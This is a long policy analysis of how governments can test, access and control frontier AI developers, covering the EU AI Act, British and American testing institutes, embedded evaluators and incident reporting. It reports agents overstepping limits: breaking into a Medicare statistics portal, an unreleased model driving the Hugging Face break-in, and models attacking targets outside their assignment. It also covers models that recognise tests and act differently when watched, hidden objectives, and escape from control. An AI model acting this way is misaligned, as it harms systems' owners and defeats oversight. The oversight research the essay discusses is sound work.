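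A president could claim emergency powers and order an AI company to stop a training run. Harry Truman claimed such powers in April 1952, when he seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against him eight weeks later because Congress had not given him the power. Even an unlawful order might therefore delay a dangerous run for weeks, which is a long time in AI development. But a government can't offer another country a lasting commitment that depends on an order its own courts may overturn.

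Informal pressure might work better, as it did when OpenAI limited its launch of GPT-5.6. But unlike delaying a launch, stopping a training run leaves a company without a finished model, and it may fall behind every competitor that continues. The White House would therefore have to persuade all the leading developers to stop together. It would also have to know that a run was under way, and the federal requirement for companies to report their largest runs ended when Biden's order was revoked.

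## What leverage European and other allied governments have

European and other allied governments mostly have power over what the leading Western AI developers sell. They can set conditions for selling a product locally, fine the seller or order the product off the market. The US government has legal authority over the staff, offices and data centres of nearly all these developers, so it can also search their offices, question their engineers under oath and, if the law allows, stop a project that no customer has used.

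Italy has restricted AI products from both an American and a Chinese company. In March 2023 its privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. The service returned four weeks later with clearer privacy notices and an age check. In January 2025 the regulator acted against DeepSeek, whose app disappeared from Italian app stores, although anyone in Italy could still download its model weights. Neither order is known to have slowed the training of the company's next model.

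A few developers do operate in allied countries. Mistral is French, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. A British statute could bind DeepMind's managers and researchers directly even though its parent company is American, but Parliament has not passed one.

### What the AI Act lets the Commission do

The European Union's AI Act covers "general-purpose" models, which can do a wide range of tasks. Any company that places such a model on the European market must comply, even if its headquarters are elsewhere. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in China's draft export controls. DeepSeek's V3 fell below the European threshold, but the largest Chinese model in ChinaTalk's October count would be above it. Arab48 notes that publishing the weights doesn't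 exempt a model with systemic risk.

Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the duties through its AI Office. Its powers over general-purpose models are exclusive, as Freshfields' *Understanding fines under the AI Act* explains, so a developer deals with one regulator and not with 27. The Commission has been able to use the following powers since 2 August 2026:

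| Article | What the Commission may ask of a developer | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 91 | Documents and any other information it needs to judge compliance | When it states its reasons and a deadline |
| 92 | Access to the model for an evaluation, through an API or other means, including source code | When the documents are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk |
| 93 | Compliance with the rules, measures against a serious risk, or the restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model | When "necessary and appropriate"; measures against a risk also need an evaluation that raised serious concern |

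A company can be fined for refusing any of these or for breaking the Act's other rules on such models. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum at 3% of the previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum is €1.5 billion. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

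According to Freshfields, turnover means that of the whole corporate group, so Google's maximum fine would depend on all of Alphabet's revenue. The maximum is based on the previous year's turnover, which favours companies that grow quickly. If turnover rose from €20 billion to €50 billion in a year, a fine imposed in the second year could not exceed €600 million.

A fine of €1.5 billion is about eleven days' sales for the company with €50 billion in annual turnover. Withdrawing from Europe would cost it far more, at €10 billion in sales a year if a fifth of its sales were there. But the articles back a withdrawal request with the same 3% fine, so the company could lose less by paying and continuing to sell. The Commission could probably fine it again, and few banks or hospitals would want to rely on a model that the regulator had told its maker to withdraw. The power to restrict sales is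 therefore strong against a company that wants a lasting business in Europe.

### The first requests and what followed

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, and Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to the 24th. The earlier date is more likely, since Mätzler's firm represents some of the developers and the 29th was a Saturday.

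The Commission required some developers to answer questions about security, testing by outside experts and how they monitor a model once it is on sale. It sent separate questions about copyright and training data to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data. Press reports have often treated all of these companies as under safety review. Arab48 reports that Chinese companies also received requests, but the Commission has not published the list of recipients, so it is unclear whether it asked any Chinese companies about safety.

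Mondaq calls the requests legally binding, but Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". Under the Act's rules for AI systems, as opposed to models, a company does not have to answer a simple request but may not give a misleading answer. For models, Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with a request. That should be enough to make most companies answer, although it is uncertain whether the Commission could have fined a company for ignoring these letters.

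In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing a Euronews report, adds that the two companies had volunteered documents that the AI Office found insufficient. On 6 November the office sent both companies further questions about how many incidents had occurred, which models caused them and which took place in Europe. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen said that both companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and she said the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing.

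She called requests for information the usual first step and said investigations were possible. The Commission has not announced an evaluation under Article 92, a finding that a company broke the rules, or a fine. Four months is a short time for a European regulator, so this is weak evidence of how firm the Commission will be. Still, nobody has yet seen its stronger powers work against a company that resists.

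The European Commission also has some power over OpenAI's main product, ChatGPT, through the Digital Services Act. It designated ChatGPT under that law in September, according to Stephenson Harwood's *Data And Cyber Update* (2026). The law requires the largest online services to assess their risks to users and submit to independent audits, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. It covers the service that Europeans use, so it gives the Commission no power over an unreleased model.

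### What these powers cannot reach

The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Its preamble indicates that the rules also shouldn't apply to a model that a developer uses only for internal work, as long as that work isn't essential to providing a product or service to others and doesn't affect people's rights. A company could therefore spend months using a very capable model to build its successor without the Act requiring a safety test of the model in use.

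The Hugging Face break-in falls close to this boundary, because an unreleased model did most of the damage. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some lawyers think the Act doesn't cover models still in testing. A Commission official replied that the rules do apply once a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market. This is sensible policy, but it strains the Act's wording, because placing a model on the market means supplying it to somebody, and OpenAI was not supplying its research model to Hugging Face. The attack also came three weeks before the Commission's enforcement powers began, which would give OpenAI's lawyers another argument.

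If a model is intended for Europe, the Act can require its developer to notify the Commission before training ends. The notice is due within two weeks of the model crossing the 10<sup>25</sup> line or the developer learning that it will, which may happen early because companies plan their computing in advance. Neither Beijing nor Washington is known to have an equivalent rule, so the Commission may hear about some American and Chinese training runs before those countries' own governments do. It still has no clear power to stop a run, and a developer that doesn't intend to sell the model in Europe doesn't have to notify it.

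AI companies can choose to stay out of Europe. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) cites a finding by the Centre for the Governance of AI that companies had delayed or withheld 11% of model releases in the EU compared with the United States. Smith blames regulation, but the figure for Britain, which has no frontier AI law, was 7%. If both markets are otherwise alike, the EU's additional rules would account for about four percentage points. Most releases reach Europe on time, which suggests that developers still find the market worthwhile. A company's departure should worry Washington more than Brussels, though, since the model would keep running in the United States and could attack a European network from there.

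### The email to Services Australia

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching public spending on health got into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Without an account or password, the agent found a way to make the server run commands sent through a public page. It read some of the portal's internal files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records.

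OpenAI learned of this in August. On 1 September Sam Altman met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, but did not mention it. The company told the government on 10 September, twelve weeks after the intrusion, in a five-paragraph email to an address that Services Australia checked once a day (HotNews.ro's *Ironia OpenAI*). OpenAI's own AI supplied some of the wording. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in November, the email at first went unnoticed. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told a parliamentary inquiry that the company should have informed those affected much earlier.

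Some of that delay was Canberra's own fault. But OpenAI had chosen when and how to send the email, because Australian law left disclosure of such incidents to the company's discretion, as Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* explains. Australia did have leverage over OpenAI's business. It had refused OpenAI and Anthropic a copyright exemption for training and made them negotiate licences with Australian rights holders. That leverage didn't help in June, because the agent reached the portal over the internet and could have done so even if OpenAI had never sold anything in Australia.

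The government has accepted every recommendation of the review that followed, and it plans a law in 2027 that will require AI companies to report such incidents immediately. OpenAI and Anthropic told Parliament they would welcome a reporting duty. Their support should make the law easier to pass, and they could lose users in Australia if they break it. A Chinese start-up with no Australian customers would have less to lose by ignoring it.

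### Testing by agreement in Britain

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which the government set up in 2023, has about £66 million a year according to the Greek news site Reporter.gr, and Bloomberg calls it the best-funded government body of its kind. It has no legal right to see a model. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, points out that AISI is not a regulator and that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access to new models or disclosure of incidents. Nor does it guarantee any action if AISI and the developer disagree about whether a model is safe, so a company could release a model that AISI had concluded was dangerous.

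Since October the government has taken some steps towards gaining legal powers. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to legislate "wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objected in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the announcement contained no new power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. She also suspected that any duty to report incidents might apply only to victims, such as operators of essential services.

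A week later the government tabled an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith, who opposes the amendment, says it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require tests of their models and penalise refusal. A developer could be covered as a critical supplier if, for example, a British energy company used its model. Britain's legal power over a company in California or Hangzhou would therefore depend on the company's model having customers in Britain. But Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that secondary legislation and consultation with industry would have to follow. In November the committee found that the United Kingdom still had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety.

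British regulators can already influence foreign developers through older laws. In the autumn, the data protection regulator announced that ten developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, had changed their practices or promised to do so after it examined how they use personal data, according to TLT's *ICO Secures Data Protection Improvements From Leading AI Developers* (2026). The changes concern matters such as privacy notices and people's right to object. They show that a medium-sized market can get concessions from both American and Chinese companies, at least when the concessions are easy to make. A demand to delay a flagship model would be much harder for a developer to accept, and it might prefer to leave Britain out of the launch.

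### When Washington objects

In September the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their newest models until the US government had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, which relays a Politico report, quotes an American official as saying this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Officials wanted time to secure American systems first. Anthropic did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model, which it said was available only to a set of American organisations.

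AISI did test OpenAI's Astra before release. OpenAI also submitted the model to American testers, which suggests that they saw it first. If so, AISI's test is consistent with the official's account, and the policy may have been about who tests first. Even so, an ally that has to wait for an American review may get a model too late for its own findings to affect the release.

Washington reversed the request within weeks. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reported on 12 October, citing the Telegraph, that developers could again share models with AISI before release. Narayan had lobbied for the change and credited a summit with King Charles III for helping to secure it. Asked how long the arrangement would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit's *UK To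 Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*). AISI has since resumed testing, and Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon among the models. Reports of the September request mentioned only OpenAI and Anthropic, so the testing of a Google model is weak evidence that the institute has regained all the access it lost.

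Conner leaves open whether the secret American review framework also restricts sharing with allied governments, but the administration can restrict sharing without it. In September, a request was apparently enough to get Anthropic to do so, and the Commerce Department's June ban on foreign nationals, as written, would also have covered British testers.

The EU could face a sharper conflict because it has a legal right to demand access. If the Commission asked for a model under Article 92 and the Commerce Department forbade its export, the developer would risk a European fine for refusing and American penalties for agreeing. It would probably obey Washington, which can prosecute its executives, and withdraw the model from Europe if necessary. The White House could also press Brussels directly. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and chip export limits against countries whose digital rules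 he considered unfair to American companies.

Allies have some leverage in return. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Dutch government licenses their export. The government has used this licensing power alongside Washington to restrict China's supply. Threatening to use it against American developers would be drastic and would also hurt ASML and European chip buyers.

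### Allies in talks with China

In talks that included China, the EU could promise to keep an unsafe model off its own market, whether OpenAI or Alibaba made it, and would have the legal power to do so. But it could not guarantee that either company would stop training such a model, or that nobody in Europe would download weights published elsewhere. Britain could offer expertise in testing, but for now it could not promise that a developer would submit to a test. Australia hopes to be able to require incident reports from 2027.

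The allies also share Beijing's interest in faster American warnings. Chinese officials worry that an American AI agent could hit China and that they would learn of it late, as happened to Australia. The incident channel agreed in September covers only the United States and China, so an ally in Australia's position would still depend on the company or on its existing links with American agencies. A wider channel would serve all these governments, and Washington might find a request for faster warnings harder to dismiss if it came from Canberra as well as Beijing.

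Passing information to China would be difficult, however. The AI Act allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with foreign regulators only under confidentiality arrangements, and China would have to agree to one. Britain's cyber bill would exclude China by limiting information sharing to partners in Switzerland, the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. If AISI found a dangerous fault in an American model and the British government wanted to warn Beijing, it might have to ask Washington to do so.

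This complicates British prime minister Andy Burnham's ambition for his country to act as "honest brokers" on AI. He told business leaders in September that he wanted a single set of global principles and standards, and Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Chinese officials may doubt the independence of an institute that can lose access to American models at the White House's request. American officials worry that a broker who talks to both sides could let sensitive details reach China.

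Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027, and the Commons committee has called for evidence on how the government could use it to secure a global convention on AI safety. The presidency would let Britain set the agenda and circulate a draft to the American and Chinese governments.

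## What government access to a private AI model means

A government with "access" to a private model may have anything from an early login to a desk in the developer's offices. In talks with Beijing, American officials could vouch for a model only as far as their own testers had seen into it, and Chinese officials would have the same problem. Access comes in five main kinds, which differ in what the tester sees:

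| What the tester sees | What the tester can establish | What stays hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The public product, through an app or API | How the released model behaves with its safeguards on, and some ways round them | What the model could do without them, and anything not yet on sale |
| The model without its safeguards | Abilities that the safeguards would block | Abilities that further training would bring out |
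| The weights and internal workings | What the model can do after retraining, and signs that it recognises a test | How it came to be that way, and how the company uses it |
| The training record (data, earlier versions, test results) | Whether training rewarded bad behaviour, and how fast abilities are growing | Whatever the company did not record or leaves out |
| The developer's staff and logs | What the company knew, when it knew, and whether it followed its own rules | What people conceal or never noticed |

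A government can have one kind of access without the others. A regulator could read a company's logs without running the model, and a tester with the model's weights may never meet anyone who trained it.

The value of access also depends on its timing. Testers who see a model during training can influence how the developer builds it. Shortly before release, they can suggest stronger safeguards or advise against releasing it. After an incident, they can find out what went wrong if they have enough time. Three outside researchers, two of them from METR, investigated the Hugging Face break-in from inside OpenAI. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had only two days on site at first and six in total. They had so much material to read that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they rated well below a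 human researcher's.

Anyone with an account can question a public product, but developers can refuse most other access unless a law or a court compels it. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, wrote that developers may engage outside assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". The EU can demand access and fine developers that refuse. Governments can also seek access through lawsuits. In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI and called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If the case goes ahead, the state's lawyers can demand internal records and question employees under oath, though long after the events.

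### Why the public product can look safer than the model

A test of the public product measures the model and its safeguards together. Suppose a model can carry out an attack in 60% of attempts, and its safeguards block 95% of requests for help with it (both numbers are invented). A tester using the public product would see the attack succeed in 0.6 × 0.05 = 3% of attempts. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without the safeguards and succeed 60% of the time. The thief could also retrain the model on hacking, which might raise the rate further.

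So a government needs to know how dangerous the model is without safeguards and how hard the safeguards are to bypass. In 2025, American testers at CAISI tested the safeguards of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses a computer on the user's behalf. They found two security flaws, but at first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the team then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker take over the computers the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

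OpenAI gave Britain's testers more access that year. According to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*, the UK AISI could use unreleased versions of OpenAI's models with some protections removed and read the company's internal policies on biological misuse. It also saw the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers) of the models that monitored for misuse. The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses.

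Removing the safeguards is risky in itself. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which its models went beyond the boundaries of a hacking test. It attributed the incidents to the test settings and controls, combined with recent models' growing abilities. A government that asks for a model without safeguards therefore has to be able to contain it.

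Even the best test of a model without safeguards gives only a lower bound on what the model can do. If a model succeeds at a task in one attempt out of ten, a tester who tries ten times will see only failures about 35% of the time (0.9<sup>10</sup>), while an attacker who tries fifty times will almost certainly succeed at least once. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025, showed awareness of being tested in about 13% of automated tests, according to G4Media's Romanian report *Cred că mă testați*.

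Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of control over AI, told NPR that it was "very difficult" to generalize results beyond the specific settings of a test (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). Anka Reuel of Stanford University said that groups of AI agents are harder to evaluate than a single model because more things can vary.

### What Britain's testers found

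In November 2024, the British and American institutes published the results of their first joint pre-release test of a model, an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It completed 90% of the hacking tasks meant for non-experts but 36% of the apprentice-level ones, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*. The testers also got the model to give answers that its safeguards should have prevented.

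By the spring of 2026 the UK AISI needed much harder tests. It had Claude Mythos Preview attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. The institute estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. In May the institute reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished it in 6 of 10 attempts.

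The jump from three to six is weak evidence that the newer version is more capable. If both versions were equally capable and nine of the twenty attempts succeeded, the newer version would still get at least six of the nine about 18% of the time. The evidence that a model could finish the attack at all is much stronger. But the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result doesn't show that the model could break into a well-defended bank.

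In September the institute reported on pre-release tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the filters against hacking switched off. In about 29% of runs, all in simulation, the model attacked targets outside its assignment without being asked to, compared with about 6% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. With the filters on, the model might mostly have refused, and the institute would have learned much less about what it tends to do without them.

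Most governments could not have run these tests, because Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected organisations and Astra was unreleased when Britain tested it. Britain learned about a serious hacking ability before most of the world could use it, but the institute had no power to delay either model.

### From weights to staff interviews

The debate about how much testers need to see predates these results. In 2024, Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors who can only question a model will miss problems. They wrote that auditors with access to the weights could search for weaknesses more efficiently, study the model's internal activity and retrain it to reveal hidden abilities. They also wanted auditors to see documents about how the developer built the model.

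A 2025 Anthropic experiment, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, gave some support to Casper and colleagues' view. Researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, then asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded and the team that could only query the model failed, though four teams are too few to settle the matter.

Internal access also helps testers evaluate models that can detect when they are being tested. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with this detection in Sonnet 4.5, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. A tester without the weights could not have run this experiment. Apollo Research (2026), a non-profit evaluator, warned in May that without deeper access, governments may soon struggle to verify claims about whether a model could escape control.

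Since then, outsiders have learned most from records and interviews. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data to see whether AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic provided test scores for unreleased models, information about training and computing, and interviews with its researchers. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, METR concluded that scores on Anthropic's own index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with much uncertainty.

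Anthropic had said it should have stronger security and internal monitoring in place by the point when two years of progress happen in one. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI* recounts that in August the company said its models had not reached that point. METR's estimate is close to that threshold, while a document Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model gave a lower figure, 1.7. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure was higher because it included new models that Anthropic had not released, so nobody could have found the difference by testing Claude as a customer.

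METR had also disagreed with Anthropic earlier in the year, after reading non-public material. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support the company's claim that the catastrophic risk from AI-automated research was very low. A reviewer who sees more of the evidence can at least tell the public when a company's argument does not fully support its conclusion.

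But outsiders can't check METR's November estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most convincing. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made the work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up could give others a roadmap for going faster (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). He may be right, but the redactions mean that a Chinese official would have to trust an American non-profit. The problem doesn't always arise. In *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot review of risks inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR said that, apart from the exceptions it noted, the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions.

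### The embedded evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside the companies with roughly an employee's access. The evaluators are supposed to watch models during training, follow decisions about them and talk to staff. On 18 September, Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first partner. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

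The fullest access arrangement so far is METR's at Anthropic. It had begun by 15 October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* adds that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly dispute. The report on the pace of Anthropic's research came from separate work that started earlier.

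Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. The non-profit SecureBio is checking the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, but it needs the company's approval to publish.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. Their access is considerably narrower:

- **Apollo Research** will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. It will look into whether models could covertly work against their developer and whether OpenAI would notice.
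- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), including failures that the company's own monitors may have missed.
- **Transluce** will spend six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's tests of how its models behave. It may not publish results about models that OpenAI only uses internally.
- **Goodfire** will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

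thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but finds the access "nothing like employee level". None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

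Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that standards for such work did not yet exist and that it expected to deepen its relationships with evaluators, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). It also said evaluators could ask to speak to employees it had not approved in advance. But an employee who knows of a problem may not want the company to know who raised it.

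METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but critics including Sacks have questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's staff and investors. Accenture has a more obvious conflict because Anthropic pays it directly for its evaluation work. On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 AI researchers signed a letter saying an evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with a frontier developer (The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*). Anthropic says funding for evaluations should come from pooled or government sources in the long term.

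The developers also have some influence over what evaluators publish. *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, a Reuters investigation carried by The Indian Express, reported that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control over the reports on 5 October. Within days, talks between Anthropic and some evaluators had progressed, and METR had secured the right to publish without a veto. OpenAI denied that it wanted to approve the full text of reports.

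None of these evaluators works for a government. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares embedded evaluation to banking supervision, in which regulators keep examiners inside the largest banks. But a bank examiner works for an agency that can order the bank to stop an activity, while METR can only publish a critical report and hope that somebody acts on it. Publication may threaten a company that is about to sell shares, but other countries can't treat it as a way for a government to keep a promise.

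### When access is meaningful

Access can help a government keep a promise about AI safety only if it comes early enough and goes deep enough, the testers are competent, and somebody has the power to act on what they find.

To be "early enough," access may have to begin during training. METR found that Anthropic had completed training runs for three unreleased models between July and October, and that these models were already helping its researchers. A test just before release would come too late to address risks during that internal use. How much access a government needs depends on the promise it is checking. Outsiders can test a filter that blocks questions about weapons, but checking a promise to report every escape of an AI agent requires logs.

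The expertise needed to test AI models is scarce. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, noted that older tests of AI agents checked only the final result, such as whether the agent had booked a flight, and missed mistakes along the way (HeadTopics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*). The Federation of American Scientists suggests that the US government bring in federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure facilities and don't depend on developers for money.

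The power to act matters because a developer may disagree with the testers. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* accepts that a government ought to have the power to stop, or at least discourage, the release of a model that carries a serious risk of catastrophe. Existing arrangements meet the four conditions unevenly:

| Who has access | Early enough? | Deep enough? | In competent hands? | Power to act? |
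| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK AISI | Often before release, if the developer agrees | Some models without safeguards | Yes | No |
| US government | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model, if the developer agrees | Unclear, since the framework is secret | At CAISI, but its findings had little effect in June | Export controls, on disputed legal grounds |
| EU AI Office | Mostly after a model goes on the market | On paper, as far as source code | Not yet tested | Fines and withdrawal from the market |
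| METR at Anthropic | Yes, during training | Records, tools and staff, but not model architecture | Yes | No, it can only publish |
| Chinese state | Before public launch, and earlier if it asks | On paper, almost everything | Unknown for frontier risks | Yes |

Britain has the UK AISI's skill and the United States has the Commerce Department's power to take a model off the market, but neither government has both, which weakens their entries.

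### What Beijing can demand, and what anyone can download

On paper, the Chinese state has more access to private AI models than any Western government. Its right to demand data in national security cases could extend to the weights of an unreleased model, and a Chinese developer would find it very hard to refuse.

Little is known about how the Chinese state uses its powers over frontier models. The internet regulator reportedly tests models for political content, and outsiders can't tell whether any ministry saw the results of the frontier-risk evaluation that DeepSeek reportedly completed. There is no public evidence that Chinese officials have observed a training run, or had a model's ability to hack or escape control tested with its safeguards removed. They may have done so in secret, but that would be of little use to a foreign government unless Beijing shared what it found.

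When a Chinese developer publishes a model's weights, foreign governments can download them, remove the safeguards, retrain the model and study its internal activity without asking or telling the developer. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) lists an evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model from Moonshot. CAISI tested DeepSeek's models in 2025 and reported that the most secure of them complied with 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models tested.

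Such tests come too late to prevent the release, and they reveal nothing about the developer's logs, staff or unreleased models. They still let Washington examine China's published models much more closely than Beijing can examine the closed American ones. Chinese testers can download the weights of the open models that OpenAI and others have published, but these are weaker than the companies' best. To assess GPT-6 Astra or Claude, they would have to use the public products, which OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer in China, or rely on results that the US government chose to share.

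## Whether Western governments could gain comparable control

A Western government seeking as much control over its AI developers as the Chinese government has over its own would first have to decide what it wanted the control for, because stopping a model, directing a company's work and knowing what the company is doing require different powers. In June 2026 the US government stopped Fable 5 without directing Anthropic's research, and British testers often know a good deal about models they can't stop.

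To keep most promises about AI safety, a government needs only to be able to find out what its AI companies are doing and to stop them. Warning another country about an escaped agent requires only the first ability, while withholding dangerous weights or capping training requires both. None of these promises requires a government to choose OpenAI's products or decide what its researchers work on.

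Matching China's control would also require less than its reputation suggests. The Chinese government can easily stop a model, but no known Chinese rule requires developers to report a large training run. A Western government with a good reporting law might therefore know more about its AI companies than Beijing knows about China's.

Six routes would give the US government more control. They run roughly from weakest to strongest:

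| Route | Power to stop | Power to direct | Knowledge gained | New law needed? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mandatory reporting | None | None | Incidents, and perhaps training runs | Yes, for a lasting duty |
| Mandatory review before release | Before release | None | The finished model and its training | Yes |
| Licensing of training | Before or during training | Only through licence conditions | Plans for each large run | Yes |
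| Defense Production Act orders | Doubtful | Yes, for national defence | Whatever officials ask for in a survey | No, but Congress has to keep renewing the Act |
| Government shareholding | Only with a veto or enough votes | The same | Little without a board seat | Perhaps |
| Nationalisation | Yes | Yes | Nearly everything | Yes |

### Mandatory reporting

A reporting law would not itself stop anything, but the incident channel with China needs such a law more than any of the stronger measures. Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* describes a Republican bill under which the Commerce Department would decide which models are capable enough to be covered. Their developers would have seven days to report dangerous activity, such as a model resisting shutdown or somebody stealing its weights. In the most serious cases, Commerce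 would have to tell congressional leaders within 48 hours. A bipartisan draft from June, which the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan summarised, would use California's deadlines but send the reports to CAISI.

In a law that requires companies to report AI incidents, the definition of an incident matters more than the reporting deadline. The AI Kill Switch Act would require reports to the Homeland Security Department, which could then order a slowdown or shutdown and fine a company up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face break-in. But the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). It therefore probably would not have applied to the break-in.

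Operators of American nuclear plants must notify their regulator within an hour of declaring an emergency, and airlines must report accidents immediately. For AI, the nearest precedent is Biden's 2023 executive order, which required developers to report their largest training runs. The order relied on the government's power to survey industry under the Defense Production Act. A president could revive the requirement without Congress, but the next president could revoke it again.

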